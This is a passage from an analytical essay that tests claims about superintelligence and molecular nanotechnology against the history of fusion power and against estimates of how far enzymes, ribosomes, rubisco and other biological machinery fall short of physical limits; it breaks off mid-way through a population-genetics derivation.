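The Sun's fuel is ordinary hydrogen, whose nuclei are single protons. For two protons to fuse, one has to turn into a neutron in the instant they meet, which almost never happens. A proton in the core takes roughly ten billion years on average to fuse. That is why the Sun has lasted so long and why its core produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre, a fifth of what a resting human body gives off per unit volume.

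A power station that sold a gigawatt of electricity would need about 2.5 gigawatts of heat. Producing that heat at the Sun's rate would take a cube of solar core about 210 metres on each side, weighing more than a billion tonnes, at 15 million degrees. The Sun holds its core together with the gravity of 330,000 Earths, and the layers above insulate the core so well that its heat takes many thousands of years to escape.

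Engineers therefore need a different fuel, and the easiest to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which are forms of hydrogen with one and two neutrons. Because the neutrons are already there, no proton has to turn into a neutron, and the reaction is far faster. It produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The neutron carries off four-fifths of the energy, while the helium nucleus can stay and heat the remaining fuel.

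Deuterium comes from water. Tritium has a half-life of twelve years and hardly exists in nature, so a power station would have to make its own by letting the neutrons from fusion hit lithium.

| | Sun's core | Magnetic reactor such as ITER | Laser-driven capsule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Ordinary hydrogen | Deuterium and tritium | Deuterium and tritium |
| Temperature | 15 million °C | About 150 million °C | About 100 million °C or more |
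| Density | 150 times that of water | About 1/250,000 as many particles as air | 100 times that of water or more |
| What holds it together | Gravity | Magnetic fields | Its own inertia |
| How long it keeps its heat | Many thousands of years | A few seconds | About a ten-billionth of a second |

### The Lawson condition

In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how well a fusion reactor has to hold its fuel. In the modern version of his criterion, the helium nuclei must heat the fuel faster than it loses heat, so that the reaction keeps itself going.

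Let *n* be the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, half of them deuterium and half tritium. The heating is proportional to *n*², because two nuclei have to meet. Let *T* be the temperature in energy units, and let τ be the *confinement time*, which is the heat stored in the fuel divided by the rate at which it leaks away. The fuel stores heat of 3*nT* per cubic metre, so it loses 3*nT*/τ. Requiring the heating to match the loss, and multiplying both sides by *T*, gives

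*nT*τ ≥ 12*T*² / (*R* *E*),

where *R* measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and *E* is the energy of the helium nucleus. For deuterium and tritium, the right-hand side is lowest at about 160 million degrees, or 14 kiloelectronvolts (keV). The condition there is

density × temperature × confinement time ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³.

A designer can trade fuel density against confinement time. At 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, the fuel in a magnetic reactor has to keep its heat for about two seconds. Fuel that stays together for only a ten-billionth of a second has to be twenty billion times denser. The two approaches need very different machines, neither of which resembles a star.

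The United States exploded the first full-scale thermonuclear bomb in 1952, proving that people could use a fission bomb to set off uncontrolled fusion.

### Ignition in a capsule

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is the only machine whose controlled fusion has released more energy than went into the fuel's container. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) explains how a shot works:

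1. Amplifiers raise a laser pulse from a billionth of a joule to about 4 million joules (megajoules, or MJ) of infrared light in 192 beams. Optics turn this into about 2 MJ of ultraviolet.
2. The beams enter a hollow metal cylinder a centimetre long and heat its inner walls to over 3 million degrees, so that they give off X-rays.
3. The X-rays blast away the surface of a 2-millimetre capsule inside the cylinder, which drives the frozen fuel inwards.
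4. At the centre the pressure reaches 500 billion atmospheres and fusion begins. The helium nuclei heat the colder fuel around them, and the burn spreads.

The laboratory began work on this in the 1960s. Its Janus laser delivered 10 joules in 1974, and NIF needs about 200,000 times as much. Shiva, a laser built between the two, used infrared light, which produced fast electrons that warmed the fuel too early and spoiled the implosion, so its successors switched to ultraviolet.

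NIF started up in 2009, and its researchers expected to break even in about three years. According to Physics World's *National Ignition Facility demonstrates net fusion energy gain in world first*, lopsided implosions and instabilities held them back, and they did not understand the implosions well enough until early 2021. That August a shot met the facility's version of the Lawson condition and released 1.37 MJ, less than the 1.92 MJ of laser light used. On 5 December 2022 the team got 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a gain of 1.5.

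The results have improved quickly since then. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that a shot on 7 April 2025 produced 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ, a gain of 4.13. Much of the improvement came from better capsules, whose diamond shells contain a little tungsten to block stray X-rays. The team found that blending the tungsten in gradually worked better than putting it in a distinct layer, because the layer's sharp edges had caused shell material to mix into the fuel.

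The record still stood in March 2026, according to *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026). *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that damaged optics had by then forced NIF to limit its laser to 1.9 MJ while engineers refurbished the worst beamlines. In April the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, approved an upgrade to 2.6 MJ (NNSA, 2026). Brunton expects the upgraded facility to start operating in 2032 and produce more than 30 MJ per shot.

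### Three kinds of success

The gain of 4.13 compares the fusion energy with the energy of the laser light, not with the electricity used to produce that light. Physics World puts the electricity at about 300 MJ a shot, while TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) gives 422 MJ. On either figure, the 2022 shot produced heat equal to about 1 per cent of the electricity used, and the record shot 2 to 3 per cent. Even a yield of 30 MJ from the upgraded laser would be less than a tenth of the electricity used.

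*Gain at the target* is therefore a result in physics, while *gain for the plant* means making more electricity than the whole site uses. If a laser turns a fraction *e* of its electricity into light, and turbines turn 40 per cent of the heat back into electricity, the target gain has to exceed 1/(0.4*e*) to run the laser alone. NIF's lasers are about 0.5 per cent efficient, so they would need a gain of about 500. NIF's designers built it to study nuclear weapons and had no reason to save electricity. The physicist Michael Campbell told Physics World that modern lasers can reach 20 per cent efficiency, which would lower the required gain to 12.5.

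*Affordable power* is harder still. The heat from the record shot would make about one kilowatt-hour of electricity, worth perhaps 10 or 20 cents, but each NIF target costs at least thousands of dollars. A gigawatt station would need nearly 300 such shots a second, plus more to power its own lasers, while NIF fires about once a day.

Campbell called the 2022 result a "Wright brothers moment". Lilienthal seems a closer match, since his gliders flew but needed a hill to start from.

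### Fusion power at the end of 2026

Most funding for fusion electricity has gone into other designs, especially the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a plasma, a thin, very hot gas of charged particles. Its gain, *Q*, is the fusion power divided by the power that heats the plasma. The highest *Q* a tokamak has reached so far is about 0.67, at JET in England in 1997. If the heaters are 50 per cent efficient, the calculation above gives a break-even *Q* of about 5, and the power needed for the magnets, pumps and refrigerators raises it further.

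SPARC, in Massachusetts, is the tokamak closest to passing a *Q* of 1. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which is building it, designed it for a *Q* above 10. In August, the company's chief executive called it "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). That month, Shankland (2026) wrote on the company's blog, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that operations would begin "in coming months", starting with low-power plasmas. SPARC will not generate electricity. CFS plans to do that with a later plant, ARC, in the early 2030s.

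The confidence rests on magnets, because fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field at a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure. SPARC's field is 12.2 tesla, against 5.3 for the much larger ITER, so at the same ratio it would produce about 28 times as much power per cubic metre. A CFS executive says that early reviewers doubted only whether the company could build such magnets. CFS successfully tested a large one in 2021 and has now tested thirteen production magnets.

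ITER, the international tokamak in southern France, aims to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, though it will not generate electricity. Its fusion power per cubic metre would be about 2,000 times the Sun's. Luo (2026), in *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency, describes the installation of the seventh of ITER's nine main modules on 25 and 26 November. Workers lowered nearly 1,400 tonnes between two modules already in place, with about 5 centimetres to spare on each side. The last two modules should be installed by mid-2027, and then welding will begin. The previous module went in almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), but under the schedule that ITER announced in 2024, it will not burn deuterium and tritium until 2039.

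Helion, a company in Washington state, has promised fusion electricity soonest. It slams two rings of plasma together, squeezes them with magnets and plans to draw current directly from the magnetic field as the plasma expands. In 2021 it expected its Polaris prototype to show net electricity as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that the goal for Polaris is now only to turn some fusion energy into electricity. Helion's first commercial plant, meant to supply Microsoft, is scheduled to "begin initial operations in 2028" and reach full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

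In 2026, two physicists published papers that cast doubt on the method. Timothée Nicolas found that a machine like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion to cover its losses. Karl Lackner found that the fuel nuclei probably cannot stay much hotter than the electrons around them, although Helion's design assumes they can. Helion replies that it can recover energy more efficiently than previously estimated, and quickly enough that the nuclei don't have time to cool. Helion shares less data than its competitors do, but a working Polaris would settle much of the dispute.

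Outside experts are more cautious about the whole industry. Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, reports that researchers think only results from an operating reactor can confirm CFS's predictions for ARC. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, expects substantial fusion power within a decade, but in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most. Mohamed Abdou of UCLA warns that one failure inside the chamber could take months to repair. Nobody has bred tritium outside a laboratory. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is "confident" that a pilot plant could make more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s, but thinks a commercial plant is more likely around mid-century.

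Cowley's dates would put net electricity nearly 120 years after Eddington's address, and commercial power about 130 years after it.

### How well the comparison fits

Critics of molecular manufacturing cite fusion as a case in which everybody accepts the principle but the engineering still takes generations. For most of that time, physicists have known the deuterium–tritium reaction well from direct measurement, which is not true of most of the reactions in a diamondoid factory.

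The first fission reactor ran four years after Hahn and Strassmann's discovery, and its builders knew of no example in nature. Uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained a chain reaction nearly two billion years ago, but nobody found the traces until 1972. Fusion power has taken more than a century so far, even though the Sun is a visible example. The difference is mostly due to the conditions each reaction needs. A pile of uranium and graphite reacts at room temperature, while fusion fuel has to be hotter than the Sun. An existence proof does little to speed up development if the example works under conditions that engineers cannot supply.

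Defenders of molecular manufacturing can answer that fusion was short of money, and this may well explain some of the delay. In 1976 the US government's energy research agency set out several possible budgets, the lowest of which would never lead to a working reactor, and spending later fell below even that. But NIF cost $3.5 billion and took thirteen years to do what its researchers had expected to do in three. Private investors have put almost $10 billion into fusion over the past decade, according to Gibney, and no fusion power station has been built. The Nanofactory Collaboration, with its few million dollars, has a much stronger case that lack of funds held it back.

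A better reply is that we can't take a star apart to study it, as we can a cell. Of the five kinds of information that an existence proof can carry, the Sun gives a reactor designer proof of possibility and little else. No one can take a sample of its core, and a sample would fall apart without the Sun's gravity. A biologist can change one amino acid in a cell's protein, test the result and try again at little cost. Fusion is therefore an unfairly pessimistic comparison for new protein machines. This reply doesn't help the case for a stiff factory in a vacuum, which has no natural example.

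They can also say, correctly, that a delay does not show that something is impossible. NIF's researchers missed their date by ten years and then succeeded. Anyone who had concluded in 2015 that laser ignition was impossible would have made the same mistake Newcomb made about aeroplanes. But the last step in the argument from cells to a decisive technology is that a superintelligence could do the work quickly, and a long delay counts directly against that.

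How much this example counts depends on why fusion took so long. Some of the delay plainly came from a failure to understand, and a better mind might have shortened it. Livermore's scientists had wondered for years whether changing the target would keep shell material out of the fuel, and their simulations showed a substantial effect. Good design also matters because small improvements near the threshold bring very large gains.

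Other parts of the delay would have been harder to shorten by thinking. Annie Kritcher, who led the design of the 2022 shot, says her team needs months and sometimes years to understand an experiment fully, and a redesigned metal cylinder can take several months to make. SPARC's magnets depend on a family of superconductors that physicists discovered only in 1986. A superintelligence might have found the material sooner, but somebody would still have had to learn how to make kilometres of tape from it.

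## How far biology falls short of physical limits

A natural example can fall far short of what physics allows. The fuel in the ITER fusion reactor, for instance, should give off about 2,000 times as much power per cubic metre as the Sun's core. Premise 3 of the argument from cells is a similar claim about living machinery. According to If Anyone Builds It, organisms are "nowhere near the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength". That is true of many parts of many organisms, but one of the two motors in ATP synthase already works about as efficiently as any motor could.

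### Headroom as a ratio

*Headroom* is the gap between how well an existing system performs and the best that physical law allows. It is easiest to express as a ratio. For speed, strength and anything else where more is better, the ratio is the physical limit divided by the actual performance. For heat and anything else where less is better, it is the actual amount divided by the lowest possible amount. A ratio of 1 means the system has reached the limit.

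Any figure for headroom should come with the two numbers it compares, because the same system has a different headroom against each benchmark. Over a year, a crop such as wheat typically stores about 1 per cent of the energy in the sunlight that falls on it. In 2008 the plant scientists Xin-Guang Zhu, Stephen Long and Donald Ort calculated that wheat's type of photosynthesis could store at most 4.6 per cent, which gives a headroom of about 5. Solar panels that use their electricity to split water store about 10 per cent as hydrogen, which gives a headroom of about 10. An ideal stack of solar cells under concentrated sunlight could turn about 86 per cent into electricity, which gives a headroom of about 86.

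The comparison with working panels gives only a minimum for biology's shortfall, since the panels fall short of their own physical limit too. In the table below, the rows for wheat and the red blood cell compare nature with a rival device, and the other rows compare it with a physical limit.

| System and measure | Actual | Limit or rival | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve fibre: signal speed | Up to 120 metres a second | Speed of light | 2.5 million |
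| Typical enzyme: catalytic efficiency | 10⁵ per molar per second | Diffusion limit, 10⁸ to 10⁹ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Red blood cell: oxygen per unit volume | 12 million molecules per cubic micrometre | Freitas's design, on paper | About 240 |
| Ribosome: energy per amino acid | About 80 *kT* | Landauer's limit, 3 *kT* | About 27 |
| Wheat: share of sunlight stored | About 1 per cent | Solar panels making hydrogen, about 10 per cent | About 10 |
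| *E. coli*: heat released in copying itself | 220 *kT* per protein bond | England's bound, 42 *kT* | About 5 |
| Motor in ATP synthase: work per ATP | About 20 *kT* | Energy in one ATP, about 20 *kT* | About 1 |

### Nerves and enzymes

A nerve passes a signal along by letting charged atoms flow through its membrane at one point, which triggers the same flow at the next point, and each step takes time. In a copper cable, the electric field carries the signal at around 200,000 kilometres a second, more than a million times as fast as a nerve does.

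Enzymes are a more surprising case, because textbooks tend to feature the fastest ones. Biochemists rate an enzyme by two numbers. The turnover number, *k*cat, is how many molecules it converts each second when it has as many as it can handle. The Michaelis constant, *K*M, is the concentration at which it works at half that speed. When its target molecule is scarce, each enzyme converts about

(*k*cat/*K*M) × concentration

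molecules a second. It cannot convert molecules faster than random motion brings them, which limits *k*cat/*K*M to between 10⁸ and 10⁹ per molar per second. *Conserved interfaces mediate multiple protein–protein interactions in a prokaryotic metabolon* uses the lower figure.

In *The Moderately Efficient Enzyme*, Bar-Even, Noor and colleagues (2011) found from measurements of several thousand enzymes that the average one has a *k*cat/*K*M of about 10⁵ M⁻¹ s⁻¹. With its target at one millionth of a mole per litre, such an enzyme converts one molecule every ten seconds, while an enzyme at the diffusion limit would convert at least 100 a second. Efficiencies vary widely, and BioNumbers' *Median kcat/KM number for the entire data set of enzymes* lists about 60 per cent of the values as lying between 10³ and 10⁶.

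Some of this gap comes from chemistry. Bar-Even and colleagues found signs that enzymes have trouble binding small or oily molecules, and that attaching a phosphate or another large group to these molecules helps. Without such a group, the diffusion limit may be out of reach, which would leave less room for improvement than the table suggests.

The rest of the shortfall seems to come from weak selection. Enzymes outside the central pathways of metabolism are about 30 times slower on average than those within them. Labourel and Rajon, in *Resource uptake and the evolution of moderately efficient enzymes*, modelled cells that compete for food and found that selection strongly favours better enzymes only up to a point. Past that point, a faster enzyme hardly helps the cell, because some other step holds the cell back.

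This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If an enzyme is slow because the organism had no use for a faster one, its slowness is not evidence that a faster one would be hard to make. Bar-Even and colleagues think laboratory evolution could improve many slow enzymes.

### An artificial red blood cell

Robert Freitas's best-known design is the respirocyte, a diamond sphere one thousandth of a millimetre across that would carry oxygen in the blood. Freitas (2002), in *Respirocytes*, says that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit volume as a natural red cell. The essay does not derive the number, but its other figures come close to it:

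1. A respirocyte holds up to 1.51 billion oxygen molecules at a pressure of 1,000 atmospheres. Its volume is 0.52 cubic micrometres, so it holds 2.9 billion molecules per cubic micrometre.
2. A red cell contains 270 million molecules of haemoglobin, each of which binds four oxygen molecules. That makes 1.08 billion in a volume of about 90 cubic micrometres, or 12 million per cubic micrometre.
3. Dividing the first density by the second gives about 240.

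So the figure of 236 seems to compare how much oxygen respirocytes and red cells hold. A red cell normally releases only a quarter of its oxygen to the tissues, whereas a respirocyte could release all of its own. By Freitas's own numbers, respirocytes would therefore deliver nearly 1,000 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red cells. Less than 3 cubic centimetres of respirocytes could deliver as much as about two and a half litres of red cells. With half a litre of respirocytes, a resting person could hold their breath for 3.8 hours.

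The estimate is sound about the gas, since oxygen takes up little room at 1,000 atmospheres, but the rest describes a machine that nobody has built. Freitas assumes flawless diamond that can safely bear 100,000 atmospheres, which gives a hundredfold safety margin. With the strength of the diamond films that bhauth cites, the margin would be between two and four. Molecules would enter and leave through sorting wheels like those Forrest described, each handling a million molecules a second. The device would also need sensors, a computer and a power plant that burns glucose from the blood. It would have 18 billion atoms in exact positions, a billion times as many as CBN's largest published carbon pattern.

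Blood might not tolerate the devices either. *Safe Bloodstream Concentration Limits for Microscale Nanorobots* (Freitas, 2025) reviews seventy years of experiments in which researchers injected small particles into animals and people. Freitas concludes that doses in the first human tests should not exceed about 0.001 per cent of blood volume. The basic dose in the 2002 essay is about 50 times this limit, and the dose for holding one's breath is about 9,000 times. At the limit, respirocytes would supply only about 2 per cent of the oxygen that red cells do.

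Red cells safely fill nearly half the blood, so Freitas hopes that smooth, specially designed surfaces could raise the limit by a factor of 100 to 1,000. This would allow the basic dose but not the larger one.

### Machines with little room left

The part of ATP synthase that makes ATP is a motor called F1. In 1998 Ryohei Yasuda, Kazuhiko Kinosita and colleagues in Japan ran it in reverse with a long protein filament attached to the shaft, and watched it drag the filament through water. Its torque is about 40 piconewton-nanometres, so in the third of a turn that one ATP drives, it does work of

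40 × 2π/3 ≈ 84 piconewton-nanometres ≈ 20 *kT*.

When the F1 motor works slowly against a load, it converts nearly all the energy in each ATP into work. No motor can do more work than the energy it receives, so F1 has almost no room to become more efficient. It could be much faster, though, as Feringa's light-driven motor shows by running at a much higher speed.

Ribosomes are somewhat further from their physical limit. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the relevant limit, which is the minimum heat released when information is erased. A bit of memory can be in either of two states. Resetting it to 0, whatever it was before, halves the number of possible states, which lowers the memory's entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses. They gain it as heat, at least *kT*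 ln 2 (about 0.69 *kT*) per bit.

Selecting one amino acid out of twenty takes log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits of information, which requires at least 3 *kT* of energy under Landauer's limit. A cell uses the equivalent of four ATP molecules, or about 80 *kT*, to add each amino acid to a protein, two to load the carrier and two at the ribosome. Christopher Kempes and colleagues made this comparison in 2017 and put protein synthesis about an order of magnitude above Landauer's limit. The best supercomputers were several orders of magnitude further away. Some of the 80 *kT* also goes to forming the bond and to speed and accuracy, so a better design could probably save less than the ratio of 27 implies.

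The physicist Jeremy England extended this kind of reasoning to a whole bacterium in 2013. A bacterium that has copied itself could in principle fall apart again into the food it came from, but this is fantastically unlikely. England showed that the more one-sided a process is, the more heat it must release:

*Q*/*kT* + Δ*S* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*),

where *Q* is the heat, Δ*S* is the change in the entropy of the replicating system in units of Boltzmann's constant, *g* is the rate at which copies form and *δ* is the rate at which they fall apart. For *E. coli*, England estimated the minimum heat at 42 *kT* for every bond between amino acids in the new cell. The actual figure is about 220 *kT*, or just over five times as much. England left out the unlikelihood of turning carbon dioxide back into oxygen, so the true minimum is probably higher and the headroom smaller.

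The bound also implies that a more durable copy has a higher minimum heat if everything else stays the same, because its *δ* is lower. A self-copying machine made of diamond would therefore have a higher minimum than an otherwise equivalent but less durable cell, although the increase would be only logarithmic.

### Rubisco

Rubisco, the enzyme that attaches carbon dioxide to a sugar in photosynthesis, looks easy to improve. In crops it processes only about three molecules a second, and it sometimes reacts with oxygen instead. At equal concentrations it reacts about 90 times as readily with carbon dioxide as with oxygen, a ratio called its selectivity. But the water in a leaf holds about 30 times as much oxygen as carbon dioxide, so there are only about 90/30 = 3 reactions with carbon dioxide for every one with oxygen. The plant spends energy recycling the unwanted product and loses carbon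 in the process.

In 2006 Guillaume Tcherkez, Graham Farquhar and John Andrews nevertheless argued that rubisco may be nearly perfect. Carbon dioxide and oxygen are both small molecules with few features an enzyme can bind to. Rubisco can distinguish between them only once they have begun to react, by binding to the partly formed product of the carbon dioxide reaction. Tighter binding makes the enzyme more selective but slows the next step. Natural rubiscos broadly fit this pattern. One red alga's rubisco is nearly twice as selective as a crop's but slightly slower. Some cyanobacteria have rubiscos that are about four times as fast as a crop's but half as selective, and they compensate by pumping carbon dioxide into a compartment around the enzyme.

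The trade-off may be looser than it first appeared. In 2019 Avi Flamholz and colleagues gathered data on nearly 300 rubiscos, many more than earlier studies had, and found that most of the correlations weakened.

Attempts to improve the enzyme itself have brought modest gains. In 2025 Julie McDonald, Matthew Shoulders and colleagues at MIT started with a very fast rubisco from bacteria that live where oxygen is scarce. They mutated it repeatedly inside *E. coli* and selected the cells that grew best in air, which made the enzyme up to 25 per cent more efficient in the presence of oxygen.

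Changes to the chemistry around rubisco have helped more:

- In 2019 Donald Ort's group in Illinois reported tobacco plants with a shorter route for recycling the product of rubisco's mistakes. In the field they grew about 40 per cent more biomass.
- In 2025 James Liao's group in Taiwan added a second carbon-fixing cycle to thale cress, a small laboratory plant, alongside the natural one. The plants grew two to three times as heavy.
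- In 2016 Tobias Erb's group in Germany built a cycle that does without rubisco altogether, using 17 enzymes from nine organisms. It runs in a test tube.

These results suggest that rubisco has less room for improvement than photosynthesis as a whole. The gains in plants came mostly from adding reactions that natural selection had never combined in those species.

### Could anything beat a cell on every count?

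When improving one quality worsens another, "best" needs a more careful definition. One design *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A design is *Pareto-optimal* if no possible design dominates it. The red alga's rubisco is more selective and the cyanobacterium's is faster, so both could be Pareto-optimal.

Jacob Cannell, who has written about the physics of brains and computers, argues that living cells are close to Pareto-optimal as self-copying machines. Cannell contrasts them with an old chipmaking process, which is not Pareto-optimal because a newer one does nearly everything better. If cells were like old chips, engineers could build artificial ones that do everything a cell does, but far faster and with far less energy. Cannell thinks physics rules this out. A machine that arranges atoms in a chosen pattern erases their previous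 arrangement, so Landauer's limit applies to building as well as computing, and England's calculation puts the heat *E. coli* releases within a factor of six of its minimum. On this view, nanotechnology would amount to bioengineering.

Bhauth similarly argued in 2023 that life has already explored the possibilities for tiny machines very thoroughly. One reader objected that all life uses the same DNA letters, yet chemists have added new ones and the cells still work. This shows that evolution left something untried. But nobody has shown that the extra letters make a better cell, and the first bacteria to carry them depended on chemists to supply the ingredients.

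Yudkowsky expects the older and more important parts of organisms to be closer to physical limits. In the 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he accepted that ATP synthase may be close to 100 per cent efficient, but pointed out that it is more than 1.5 billion years old and that all metabolism depends on it. Brains are much younger, and he estimated that they compute about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows.

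Cannell disagrees with Yudkowsky about the brain, mainly because they use different limits. Yudkowsky uses Landauer's minimum, which is the energy needed to erase a single bit slowly. A brain needs more energy than that because it has to work quickly and reliably and send signals over long distances. Cannell includes this extra energy and puts the brain near its limit too. Yudkowsky's ratio is better for judging what physics ultimately permits, and Cannell's for judging what a practical machine could gain.

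The enzyme data fit Yudkowsky's pattern fairly well, since the enzymes of central metabolism are faster than the others. The data also count against a strong version of Cannell's view. Splitting one ATP releases nearly 30 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit, so a critic who debated Cannell thought that even copying genetic messages could take a tenth of the energy.

Trade-offs in nature can also be misleading about physical limits. Enzymes that survive high temperatures are often slow, but *How far can you go?* (Kell and Roberts, 2026) argues that nothing in physics requires an enzyme to give up speed to gain stability, although many biochemists have assumed it must. Natural and laboratory evolution both search close to existing proteins, where most mutations reduce stability, so researchers have seen only a small and biased sample of possible enzymes. Two natural enzymes that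 look Pareto-optimal when compared with each other may both be far from the best possible.

Even if Cannell is right, Pareto-optimality is a weak defence against a rival machine. Suppose a new machine has an even chance of beating a cell in each of ten independent respects. It would beat the cell in all ten only about once in a thousand times, so nearly every cell would count as undominated. A decisive technology would only have to be better in the respects that decide the contest. Cars replaced horses on the roads even though they do not dominate horses, which eat grass, heal themselves and produce foals.

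Fast copying would probably be one of those, and the case for artificial machines is weaker here than it sounds. Drexler estimated that a factory could copy itself in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, which is only slightly faster than *E. coli*, which can double in about 20 minutes.

### Why has it not evolved already?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a test for anyone who hopes to improve on evolution. They wrote it for medicine, where they define an enhancement as something that makes part of the body work better than its normal healthy range or gives it a new ability. Their *evolutionary optimality challenge* asks why, if a change would be an enhancement, people have not already evolved that way. They suggest three kinds of answer:

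- *Changed trade-offs*. Natural selection adapted the body to conditions that no longer hold. Food was scarce for early humans, for instance, so a brain that used more energy may have been too expensive then but affordable now.
- *Different goals*. Natural selection favours reproduction, and people want other things as well. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could turn a BMW into a crude device for collecting rain.
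- *Evolutionary restrictions*. People have tools and materials that natural selection could not use.

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), the updated version, uses Freitas's red cell as an example of a restriction, because no organism could produce the cell's materials or pressures. But the challenge remains unanswered if evolution could have reached the same result by other means, and in this case it could. In 2020 researchers reported that a Cuvier's beaked whale had stayed under water for 3 hours and 42 minutes, almost exactly as long as Freitas says a resting human could with his red cells. The whale carries a great deal of oxygen in its muscles and uses it slowly.

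The limits on what evolution can build explain why no animal has diamond blood cells, but not why humans can't hold their breath for hours, as some whales can. A better explanation is that early humans had little reason to dive deep, and the whales' adaptations have disadvantages for an animal that lives on land. Someone who wants the ability today has goals other than the survival and reproduction that natural selection favors.

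For rubisco, all three answers apply. The enzyme evolved when the air contained far more carbon dioxide and almost no oxygen, so its mistakes did little harm. The trade-off has since changed, but this is only part of the answer, since plants have had hundreds of millions of years to adapt. Farmers also want different traits from those natural selection favours. They want a large harvest from a whole field, and they supply the water and fertiliser, while a wild plant has to survive bad years and compete with its neighbours. Finally, Ort's group inserted genes from a pumpkin and an alga into tobacco, which could hardly have acquired them by mutation. Bostrom and colleagues call such planning an advantage over natural selection, because an engineer can start with the goal and make all the necessary changes at once.

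Ort's tobacco and Freitas's red cell both have an answer to the challenge. The genes for the tobacco were available, and researchers could insert them with standard methods. The red cell, however, has to be made with tools that evolution lacked and people still lack. Bostrom and Sandberg write that with the right tool "any dimwit" can sometimes do what the most ingenious engineer could not do without it, but for the red cell, most of the work would be in making the tool.

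### From permitted to possible soon

The size of the gap between biology and a physical limit is also a poor guide to how hard it is to improve on biology. With copper wire and batteries, engineers sent signals more than a million times faster than nerves do, and commercial telegraphs were running before Hermann von Helmholtz first measured the speed of a nerve signal in 1850. Rubisco probably has much less room for improvement, but decades of effort have improved it only slightly.

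Kell and Roberts use a word game to show how far random search can fall short of the best possible result. They score a string of 100 letters by adding up the distances in the alphabet between neighbouring letters. With the twenty letters that stand for amino acids, the highest possible score is 2,376. One random string scored 771, so its headroom, the ratio of the highest possible score to its own, was about 3. From trials, they estimate that the best of 10¹⁵ random strings would score only about 1,533. Yet anyone who knows the scoring rule can write down the best string in a minute by alternating A and Y.

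How much an enzyme could improve doesn't depend on whether anyone knows the rule that gives its speed from its sequence. Nobody has a complete rule for real proteins, but Kell and Roberts think machine learning could approximate one well enough to find much better enzymes. They estimate that this would take about 100,000 to a million examples for a typical protein, sometimes fewer, and a laboratory would have to make and measure them.

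## What the length of evolution's search says about difficulty

People draw opposite conclusions from life's roughly four-billion-year history. Some think molecular machinery must be very hard to design, since natural selection needed so much time and so many organisms to produce it. Others think it can't be that hard, because a process with no foresight produced it, and a designer who can plan ahead should be far quicker. Yudkowsky expects designers to be quicker, and his 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* repeats biologist Cynthia Kenyon's remark that a graduate student can do in an hour what evolution could not do in a billion years.

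Both sides treat natural selection as an *evolutionary search*, a process that tries variants and keeps those that reproduce best. The length of the search depends on what one counts.

### Years, generations, organisms and variants

| What to count | Amount |
|---|---|
| Years since life began | About 4 billion |
| Generations of bacteria, at one a day | About 1.5 trillion |
| Generations of human ancestors since the split from chimpanzees, at 25 years each | About 240,000 |
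| Organisms that have ever lived | 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ |
| Possible changes of a single DNA letter in *E. coli* | About 14 million |

Evolution found its oldest machinery in a small part of the billions of years it has run. In 2024 Edmund Moody and colleagues estimated that the last common ancestor of all living things lived about 4.2 billion years ago. It must already have had ribosomes, since all its descendants do. The Earth is about 4.54 billion years old, so if that date is right, evolution took at most a few hundred million years to produce the ribosome, where Drexler's route begins.

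Evolution tried far fewer distinct variants than the number of organisms suggests. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites the very rough estimate of that number in the table. Nearly all of those organisms were bacteria or similar cells, and nearly all were exact copies of their parents. In *E. coli*, only about one division in a thousand produces a new mutation. Most of these mutations had also occurred before in other cells. The *E. coli* genome has 4.6 million letters, each of which can change into three others, and in a flask of a hundred billion bacteria almost every one of these changes happens in each generation.

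A protein of 100 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, so even 10⁴⁰ organisms could have tried only a negligible fraction of them. Evolution has repeatedly tested the closest variants of existing proteins, but almost none of the distant ones. If bacteria lack a useful device that one mutation would give them, something is probably wrong with the device, but an engineer can infer very little from the absence of a device unlike any existing protein.

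### How long a good mutation takes to spread

Population geneticists can calculate how fast the search proceeds. Suppose carriers of a new mutation leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as everyone else. The mutation starts as one copy in a population of *N* and multiplies by about 1 + *s* each generation, so it becomes common after about ln(*N*)/*s* generations. The old version is now the rare one, and it takes about as long again to dwindle to a single copy. Spreading through the whole population therefore takes about

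2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

*Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint* (Stephan, 2025) gives the same formula for organisms with one copy of each gene.

Most good mutations die out by bad luck while they are still rare. Let π be the chance that the line descending from the first carrier survives. If the number of offspring varies randomly around an average of 1 + *s*, then

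1 − π = e^(−(1 + *s*)π),

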